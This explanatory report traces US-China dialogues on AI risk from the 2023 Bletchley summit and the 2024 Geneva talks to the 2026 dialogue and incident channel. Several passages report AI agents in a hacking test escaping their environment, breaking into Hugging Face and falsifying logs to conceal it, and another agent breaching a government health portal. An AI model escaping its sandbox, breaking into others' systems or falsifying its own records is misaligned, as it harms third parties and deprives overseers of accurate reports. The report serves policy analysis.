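# US-China cooperation on AI risk and why it has been hard to sustain

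## What the two countries talk about, and through which channels

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) credits the United States and China together with most of the world's progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Each government treats the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Since 2023 they have also talked, on and off, about its risks.

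In 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement from a summit in Britain acknowledging that AI could do catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first round of bilateral talks on AI risk, but no second round followed. In September 2026 the two governments set up a new dialogue. US texts call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because President Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI", and Chinese texts call it the AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which otherwise nearly match. The meetings have been intermittent, but some of the statements still stand, so whether the cooperation has been short-lived depends on which of the two is meant.

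### The risks both governments name

Both governments worry that terrorists or criminals could use AI to do damage that once took the resources of a state. A small group without trained biologists, for example, might use a model to learn how to make a biological weapon. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the talks might cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that Chinese contacts had voiced the same concern about AI and biology.

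The two countries have less common ground on hacking. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has warned that AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks easier and cheaper, but his examples were American models (Mint, *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*). Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government wants criminals to have such tools, but each suspects that the danger comes from the other country.

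A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. This worry has become more concrete with the spread of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online without step-by-step instructions. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with models from the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. It adds that Australia later reported a breach of a government health data portal by an OpenAI agent.

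Chinese officials speak in general terms about the risk of losing control of AI. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". President Xi Jinping said at the White House in September 2026 that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

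The agreement does not extend to remedies. China's foreign ministry has dismissed calls from US technology leaders to pace AI development for safety as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

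Military AI raises a different fear, that a clash could escalate into a larger war neither side chose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than an adversary, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. In a hypothetical case, a system could mistake a naval exercise for the start of an attack and recommend a strike to an officer who has minutes to decide. Liao conceded that concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war are still lacking.

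A runaway AI agent could be mistaken for an attack even if no weapon were involved. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, who pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

Some systematic evidence suggests that the overlap goes beyond summit language. Siddiqui and colleagues coded the risks described in 44 government and company documents from the two countries, working line by line in the original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on matters such as transparency to users. The finding should be discounted somewhat because the team collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump rescinded the Biden administration's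 executive order on AI, which supplied much of the American material. The team also relied on discussion among the researchers rather than a formal measure of how consistently they coded. Even so, it is hard to argue from these documents that the talks failed because the two sides feared different things.

### Taiwan and export controls

Older disputes, including one over Taiwan, affect any conversation between Washington and Beijing. China claims Taiwan, a self-governed island that buys weapons from the United States, as its own territory. In May 2026 the Communist Party's *People's Daily* called Taiwan "the first red line that cannot be crossed", PBS reported. The same week, senior House Democrats urged Trump to go ahead with $14 billion of arms sales to the island, according to 2 News' *Trump China*. Taiwan is also the world's leading chipmaker, so the dispute over its status bears directly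 on AI.

The other dispute is over US export controls, which require a licence to supply China with advanced chips, chipmaking tools or certain AI models. The first Trump administration began restricting chips in 2020, and the Biden administration widened the rules four times. By November 2026, the best chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier chip from the US company Nvidia. China has leverage in rare earths and in metals such as gallium and germanium, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that month after new US curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

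Either dispute can stop talks on AI safety, even though neither is about it. Diplomats call it linkage when a government makes talks on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) argued that nobody can fully separate a dialogue on AI from the wider relationship, and noted that China used the Geneva meeting to protest against US restrictions. In September 2026 the negotiators tried to keep the subjects separate. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI.

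### Official and unofficial channels

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part and whom they represent. In track one talks, serving officials speak for their governments. Mid-level officials attended the Geneva meeting, while the 2026 dialogue is at a higher level. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, set it up under the existing trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

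Only track one talks, which are between government officials, can commit a government to anything. Participants can agree to a text, promise another meeting or open a communication line. But they work within instructions from their capitals, and American officials cannot bind the Senate, which has to approve any treaty by a two-thirds vote. Officials on both sides also have good reason to say little, because whatever they say counts as their government's position.

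Track two dialogues bring together experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments and cannot commit them to anything. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security for about seven years. Edelman, a participant, presents this lack of authority as the main attraction, because participants can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" and remain free to pick up an idea or ignore it. He added that officials seldom have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of a single question. He has an interest in the format, and he said only that it may contribute better ideas than official dialogue, not that it has better access.

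Track 1.5 lies between the two and mixes outside experts with serving officials who attend in a private capacity. The officials can hear arguments first-hand, try out proposals and report the responses to their ministries. Their remarks bind no one, though the same remarks in a track one meeting would be statements of policy. The arrangement depends on everyone in the room respecting that difference, and a government can use the ambiguity to send a signal without officially standing behind it.

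### How much each form of agreement binds

Before the Geneva meeting, neither side expected tangible outcomes, as RSIS observed. The main achievement was that they met.

The September 2026 agreement on AI sets up a dialogue, which is a promise to keep meeting. It commits the two governments to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and schedules the next exchange for November 2026, but sets no date for the one after that. The two countries have used this format before. In April 2017 Trump and Xi created four standing dialogues, including one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, and the White House reported in its account of Trump's visit to China later that year that all four had already met.

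A declaration is a public statement of policy by leaders. It imposes no legal duty or inspections, so the pressure to comply comes from the embarrassment of being seen to break it. Examples include the Bletchley Declaration and the 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 falls slightly short of even this. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. China's Xinhua news agency used more general wording, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's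 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

A communication line is no more legally binding than a declaration, but it takes more work to maintain because somebody has to staff it. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is meant to let each warn the other of a serious AI incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report such incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and probably assign technical staff. The investor Stephen Wu raised similar questions with the news agency AFP, asking what counts as an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line.

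Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks such talks could serve as a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the chance of one side misreading the other. A line between the two governments cannot do that if one of them does not answer, and the published wording does not require either to call.

A treaty creates duties in international law and can include verification, which lets each party check that the other is keeping its promises. The US and China have no treaty on AI as of early December 2026, and none appears to be close. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP shortly before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The summit produced a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and the unwritten understanding on military use. Everything the two governments have agreed bilaterally on AI therefore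 depends on both continuing to honor it voluntarily.

### How an arrangement ends, and how to tell

Some channels end in a public suspension, in which one government announces that it is halting talks, usually in protest at something else. Beijing might call off a round of AI talks over an arms sale to Taiwan, for instance. The government uses the announcement to register its objection, but leaves open what the other side would have to do for the talks to resume.

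The official talks of 2024 lapsed. Nobody scheduled another meeting, and after some months it became clear that there would not be one. A lapse attracts no news coverage and is harder to date than a suspension. It is also harder to explain, since no one has to give a reason. A slow period is easy to mistake for a lapse. Ryan Hass, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, describes progress there as "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then a sudden advance.

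An arrangement can also remain on paper after it has stopped affecting what anyone does. This is especially common with declarations, because they have no expiry date and a government gains little by renouncing one. China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration still stands, but China did not join the intergovernmental statement at the follow-up summit in Seoul six months later, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out.

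A US-China agreement on AI can be called short-lived because the meetings stopped, because a government withdrew from the text, or because the promise never changed anyone's conduct. A single agreement may be short-lived in one of these senses but not another. Dates and communiqués are usually enough to establish whether meetings stopped or a government withdrew. Conduct is much harder to judge, because a government may promise only what it already meant to do. The United States had committed itself to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, two years before Biden and Xi agreed on the principle, so the agreement required nothing new of Washington. Any change would have been in China's conduct, which outsiders cannot check.

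## The first official AI talks, 2023 to 2025

### Bletchley and Woodside

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed its declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said the gravest dangers, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", came from "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

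The countries promised only that each would write its own policies, which could differ from the others', and that all would support shared research into the risks and meet again in 2024. None promised to stop building anything, and American and Chinese officials did not have to talk to each other.

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, near San Francisco. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records a looser agreement to strengthen dialogue and cooperation in various areas, including "China-U.S. government talks on AI", and does not mention the risks or safety of AI.

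The difference between the two texts mattered because Xi complained at the same meeting that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", and asked Biden to lift the sanctions. Biden replied that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technologies from being used against its own security. A Chinese official working from the Chinese text could reasonably expect talks on AI to include chips, while an American working from the US text would expect a discussion of dangerous models.

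The agreement also created no body for the AI talks and set no date for them, although the leaders set up a working group on counternarcotics and restarted several named military channels. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, called the result modest and said the form and substance of the talks were both unclear.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, raised the AI dialogue with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, in Bangkok in January 2024. He said afterward that it could start within a few months, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. Sullivan later told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Xi and Wang seemed convinced in private that AI required some cooperation, but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

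### One day in Geneva

Before the two delegations met, US officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI and were "not looking to develop a joint statement", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024). They also ruled out joint research on frontier models and any negotiation over US technology controls. They would not say whether the talks would cover AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

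The meeting took place at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that it lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. They brought colleagues from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls that Washington had ruled out negotiating.

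Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, lists officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government named anyone from its armed forces or defense ministry.

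The two governments then published separate accounts. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) described the discussion as "candid and constructive", and "candid" in diplomatic language usually means that the two sides disagreed. It added that the United States had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI", including by China. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) noted that Watson gave no example. It also quoted the Chinese foreign ministry, which, in the article's translation, took "a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI.

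The governments also differed over who should make the rules. China wanted the United Nations to be "the main channel" for governing AI, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The Americans spoke of building a global consensus around safe, secure and trustworthy systems, and did not mention the UN.

The two sides agreed on little. By the Chinese account, both recognized that AI brings risks as well as opportunities and promised to keep carrying out what their presidents had agreed in California. Watson affirmed the need for open lines of communication. Neither government announced a date for another meeting, although the Chinese had called this one the "first meeting" of a dialogue, so they presumably expected more.

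### Why the meeting achieved so little

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans came with high hopes and soon lost them. The attendees said the Chinese officials treated worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The newspaper's account is from the American side, but the Chinese readout is consistent with the part about export controls.

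MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Singer (2026) gives much the same account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* and adds that the Chinese diplomats wanted the controls lifted.

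Yang's department handles relations with the United States, and Geopolitechs took the make-up of the delegation as a sign that China saw the talks mainly as part of that relationship and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety. By contrast, China had sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to Bletchley.

But the contrast between experts and diplomats is oversimplified. Yang brought people from several bodies that regulate or fund Chinese technology. Chhabra and Center were policy officials, and Karman Lucero wrote in Project Syndicate that both worked mainly on policy for emerging technologies. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, though neither government's statement mentions them. The Japan Times reported that both sides wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer, so military uses may well have come up,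 but there is little evidence that they dominated the meeting.

A government also chooses its delegates to suit the conversation it wants. If Beijing meant to talk about the bilateral relationship, Yang was the right person to send, and sending more engineers with him would not have changed his instructions.

In his Brookings conversation with Edelman, Ryan Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. Hass had left government years before and offered no details, but the record supports him on the agenda. The Chinese sought relief from US technology limits and proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). American officials had publicly ruled out both before the talks began.

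It is harder to believe that more preparation would have saved the meeting. China-US Focus describes months of preparatory contact, and the officials had half a year after Woodside to compare agendas. They could have discovered the clash sooner but could not have removed it, because Washington was unwilling to trade. Singer writes that in 2024 the United States rejected any bargain of "chips for safety", in which it would ease controls on advanced chips in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Better groundwork might have moved the argument about chips into separate talks, as the negotiators tried to do in 2026.

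Chinese accounts blame the restrictions. Observers quoted in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* said that Washington's "obsession" with treating AI as a field of competition was hindering cooperation. Global Times is a state newspaper and would be expected to say so, but the American participants' recollections support the claim that export controls dominated the meeting. Sullivan offered a version of the Chinese view when he said that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". An official who thinks the United States is using chip controls to hold China back has reason to distrust an American proposal to discuss limits on AI.

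Another reason, according to Sullivan, was that Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, was close or was the right goal. They were more interested in using AI across the economy, so discussing systems escaping control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that this indifference was sincere. He pointed out that heads of Chinese laboratories have complained openly that they lack the computing power to compete at the frontier, so they did not fall behind by choice.

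Whichever of them is right, China had endorsed a declaration on "issues of control" only six months earlier. Siddiqui and colleagues found that government documents from the two countries list similar dangers, but such lists may not show how much each government would give up, or even how long it would talk, to deal with any one of them.

The evidence best supports a clash of agendas as the reason the Geneva talks achieved little. The Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks but not export controls, which the Chinese wanted to discuss. The choice of delegates and weak preparation made the clash worse but did not cause it. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the talks produced no significant results but says both sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

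### Agreement at the United Nations

The two governments were also cooperating at the UN in New York. On 21 March 2024, eight weeks before the Geneva talks, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The United States had drafted it, and China was among the 123 co-sponsors. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and calls for protecting human rights in how people design and use them. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

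China's resolution followed on 1 July and urged wealthy countries to close the AI gap with poorer ones, including by sharing knowledge and transferring technology. More than 140 countries sponsored it, the United States supported it, and the Assembly adopted it, again by consensus (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*).

One US official told Breaking Defense that the Americans had "negotiated very hard" with China over the wording of the March text. The two countries worked together both before and after the difficult Geneva meeting, so it is hard to argue that export controls had spoiled every conversation about AI.

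Still, the resolutions were easy to support because neither is binding and both deal only with civilian AI. Each government could present itself as a leader without giving anything up, and a country that opposed either resolution would have been almost alone among 193 members.

The two countries were still in dispute over technology. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and in the same press conference condemned a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The Chinese resolution, which the United States had backed, calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and Fu argued that the American measures did not meet that standard.

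### How the talks lapsed

The disappointing first meeting did not by itself end the dialogue. China-US Focus reported that Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, said in June 2024 that the United States wanted to continue. He also suggested that the two governments could compare how they align advanced models with human values. In July China halted talks on nuclear arms control over US arms sales to Taiwan, but it announced no halt to the AI talks.

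In late August, Sullivan spent two days in Beijing with Wang Yi. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that they agreed to a video call between military theater commanders and a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The next day Sullivan discussed AI safety with Xi, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

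The commanders' call was arranged within two weeks and held in September, but the second round of AI talks never took place. Nobody has publicly explained the difference, though the US presidential election was about two months away, and Chinese officials had little reason to hurry into talks with an administration that might soon be gone.

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, after Trump had won the US election. They made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons and praised their countries' "candid and constructive dialogue on AI". The two governments had held one meeting in that dialogue by then. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) contains no plan for a second AI meeting.

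Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team that they should continue the dialogue. He recalled that they did not seem particularly interested and took a far more laissez-faire view of AI. He has a stake in this version because it puts the end of the talks after his time in office. But Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also dates the standstill to the start of Trump's second term in early 2025, after which the second round "was never placed on the agenda". Notably, the Chinese university pointed to the change of administration when it could easily have blamed export controls.

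A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. The administration didn't need to, because no further meeting was scheduled.

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. About 60 countries and organizations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and cautioned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes.

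Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, did not sign the Paris statement either, so the American refusal was not a rejection of China in particular. The statement also had less to do with catastrophic risk than the 2023 Bletchley declaration. But the refusal removed another place where the two countries might have agreed. China signed in Paris, after staying out of the agreement that the United States had joined in Seoul the year before.

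For most of 2025 the two governments fought over trade. That autumn China announced rare earth export controls so broad that Sullivan called them "extreme". Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States lowered some tariffs and postponed a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

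The two presidents set up no channel on AI. In China's account of the meeting, Xi named AI as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious disease, but nothing followed from that at the time. AI safety was not yet something either president would spend effort on. Hostility alone cannot explain the omission, because they got along well enough to settle much larger disputes that day. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, said that "almost no" American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

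Officials next held formal talks on AI in September 2026, about 28 months after Geneva. Some writers, including the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian, put the gap at two years (Xiao 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*), which is closer to the time between Geneva and May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue. Biden was president for the first eight months after Geneva, and his government had China's agreement in principle to a second round for nearly five of them.

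## The talks that resumed in 2026

### Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

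Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to the model, rather than putting it on general sale, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). None of the launch partners Anthropic named was Chinese, although Chinese companies use much of the same software. Anthropic also argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

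Each government saw a threat in the other country's models. Analysts told Reuters that Beijing's priorities for talks included Mythos and how Washington would control the release of later models (Chen, 2026, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*). Washington worried that a Chinese laboratory would build a model with the same hacking ability as Mythos (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

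Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Singer argued that such models had made it possible to have the conversation that failed in 2024. He said Chinese models would probably match them soon, and that neither government could then contain the danger alone. He also pointed out that Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called similar to his company's. By the American account, Chinese officials had treated such risks as theoretical at the 2024 talks in Geneva.

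The timing supports Singer. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, they set up no channel on AI. By 6 May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that the two governments were considering official AI talks led by Bessent, according to Fudan University. Mythos was probably not the only cause, because a state visit gives both governments a reason to look for things to announce. But that incentive does not explain why they chose AI this time and not in Busan.

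According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators explained the talks differently, saying Washington wanted them because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed in particular to China's AI partnerships with 28 countries, which China announced in July, two months after the presidents had agreed to talk.

The break-in at Hugging Face also came too late to prompt the talks, though it may have shaped their agenda. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped during a test of their hacking ability. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that the test environment was closed, with limited internet access. The models used a great deal of computing power to find a way onto the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face for material that might help them pass the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI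 had recently launched, and a more capable unreleased model.

Hugging Face had described the attack publicly the week before. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was, though it suspected a leading AI laboratory. If the target had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether Washington had ordered the attack. Reuters reported the plan for September talks on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, and by the time the talks began, the United States had a proposal for the two countries to warn each other of such incidents. The break-in plausibly prompted that proposal, but no official has publicly said so.

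### From Beijing to New York

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a "protocol" of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces the interview. Fudan University observed that Bessent's framing moved the subject away from military competition between the two countries and toward a threat they shared. It also meant that neither government had to accept limits on itself.

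Bessent was less accommodating in other remarks. He said the United States could discuss AI with China because the US was ahead, and that it would put American values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". After such remarks, a Chinese official would have had trouble presenting the talks as cooperation between equals.

Trump seemed undecided about guardrails. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed them but that they were hard to impose "when we are competing with each other", and a moment later he said he wanted some. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to start government talks, which the White House had not yet formally announced. The Next Web reported that the two governments had not publicly agreed on what any guardrails would cover.

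Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. In July preparations were still at an early stage, and Chinese authorities had not decided which officials to send. One of Chen's sources said that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. American participants had made a similar complaint about the Chinese after Geneva, but in 2026 the United States was sending a political appointee, its Treasury Secretary.

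By early September the US side had suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. It also wanted to raise accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models. According to Chen, Chinese officials stressed in preparatory meetings that the talks were important and saw them as a major result for the coming summit. One source said Beijing might consider Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's technology policy, as an alternative to He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart.

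Bessent met He in New York a few days before the summit. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that on 24 September China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI. China had also called the 2024 meeting in Geneva the first, so the ministry seems to have regarded the 2026 talks as a new process rather than a second round of the old one.

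### The two texts of September

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next day, China published its own list of eight items, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces in full. AI is seventh on China's list.

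The table compares the AI passages. The American wording is from the fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording is from Xinhua and matches the State Council's text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
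| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

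The difference over the dialogue's status probably means little, because both governments also state when the next exchange will take place. Both wrote that they had agreed to establish the incident channel, so neither claimed that it existed yet.

The American wording, "by November", is looser than "in November" because it also covers a meeting in October. A Treasury spokesperson had said earlier in September that the two sides "may meet in October". The phrase "next exchange" also implies that there had already been one, presumably the meeting in New York.

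The two sides use different names partly because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, and continued to say "AI".

The wording could still cause trouble. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who read "SI incidents" in that sense could exclude almost everything that has gone wrong so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Washington currently uses the term for AI in general, so the two texts have the same scope as long as it keeps that usage.

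Both governments left out much of what Bessent had described in May. Their AI passages do not mention a protocol, best practices or non-state actors, and neither government promised to test or delay a model or to limit what its companies build. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

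### What the incident channel still lacks

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

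Singer had recommended in May that the talks begin with testing. He thought the two sides could compare how they organize red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem. He advised against sharing methods for making models reveal sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger.

EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that China's public summary did not list testing or human judgment as subjects. Both were therefore American expectations for the agenda, and it is not clear that Beijing had accepted them.

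Bessent said either government would be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. But neither government has said publicly what counts as serious. The US proposal in New York covered only incidents with implications for national security, and the September texts contain no such limit. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

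The Hugging Face case shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, with no known harm to anyone in China. Under a national security test, Washington might reasonably have said nothing. But if the threshold is any serious incident involving an American model, Washington should have told Beijing, probably before OpenAI had finished investigating.

Bessent's wording also implies that an incident belongs to the country whose model caused it. That works when a company runs the model on its own servers and can see what it is doing, but less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If criminals in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, officials in Beijing might know less about the attack than officials in Washington.

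Nobody has said who would staff the line. Bessent and He are economic officials, and their trade talks are not an obvious place to handle urgent calls about cyberattacks. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. Either line could handle a case in which an AI agent got into a military network, and the governments have not explained how the two would work together.

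The September texts also leave open what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, compared the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, and argued that the United States and China still lack a common understanding of how to respond. The government giving the warning would at least need to provide enough detail for the other to find the agent and block it. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

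### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

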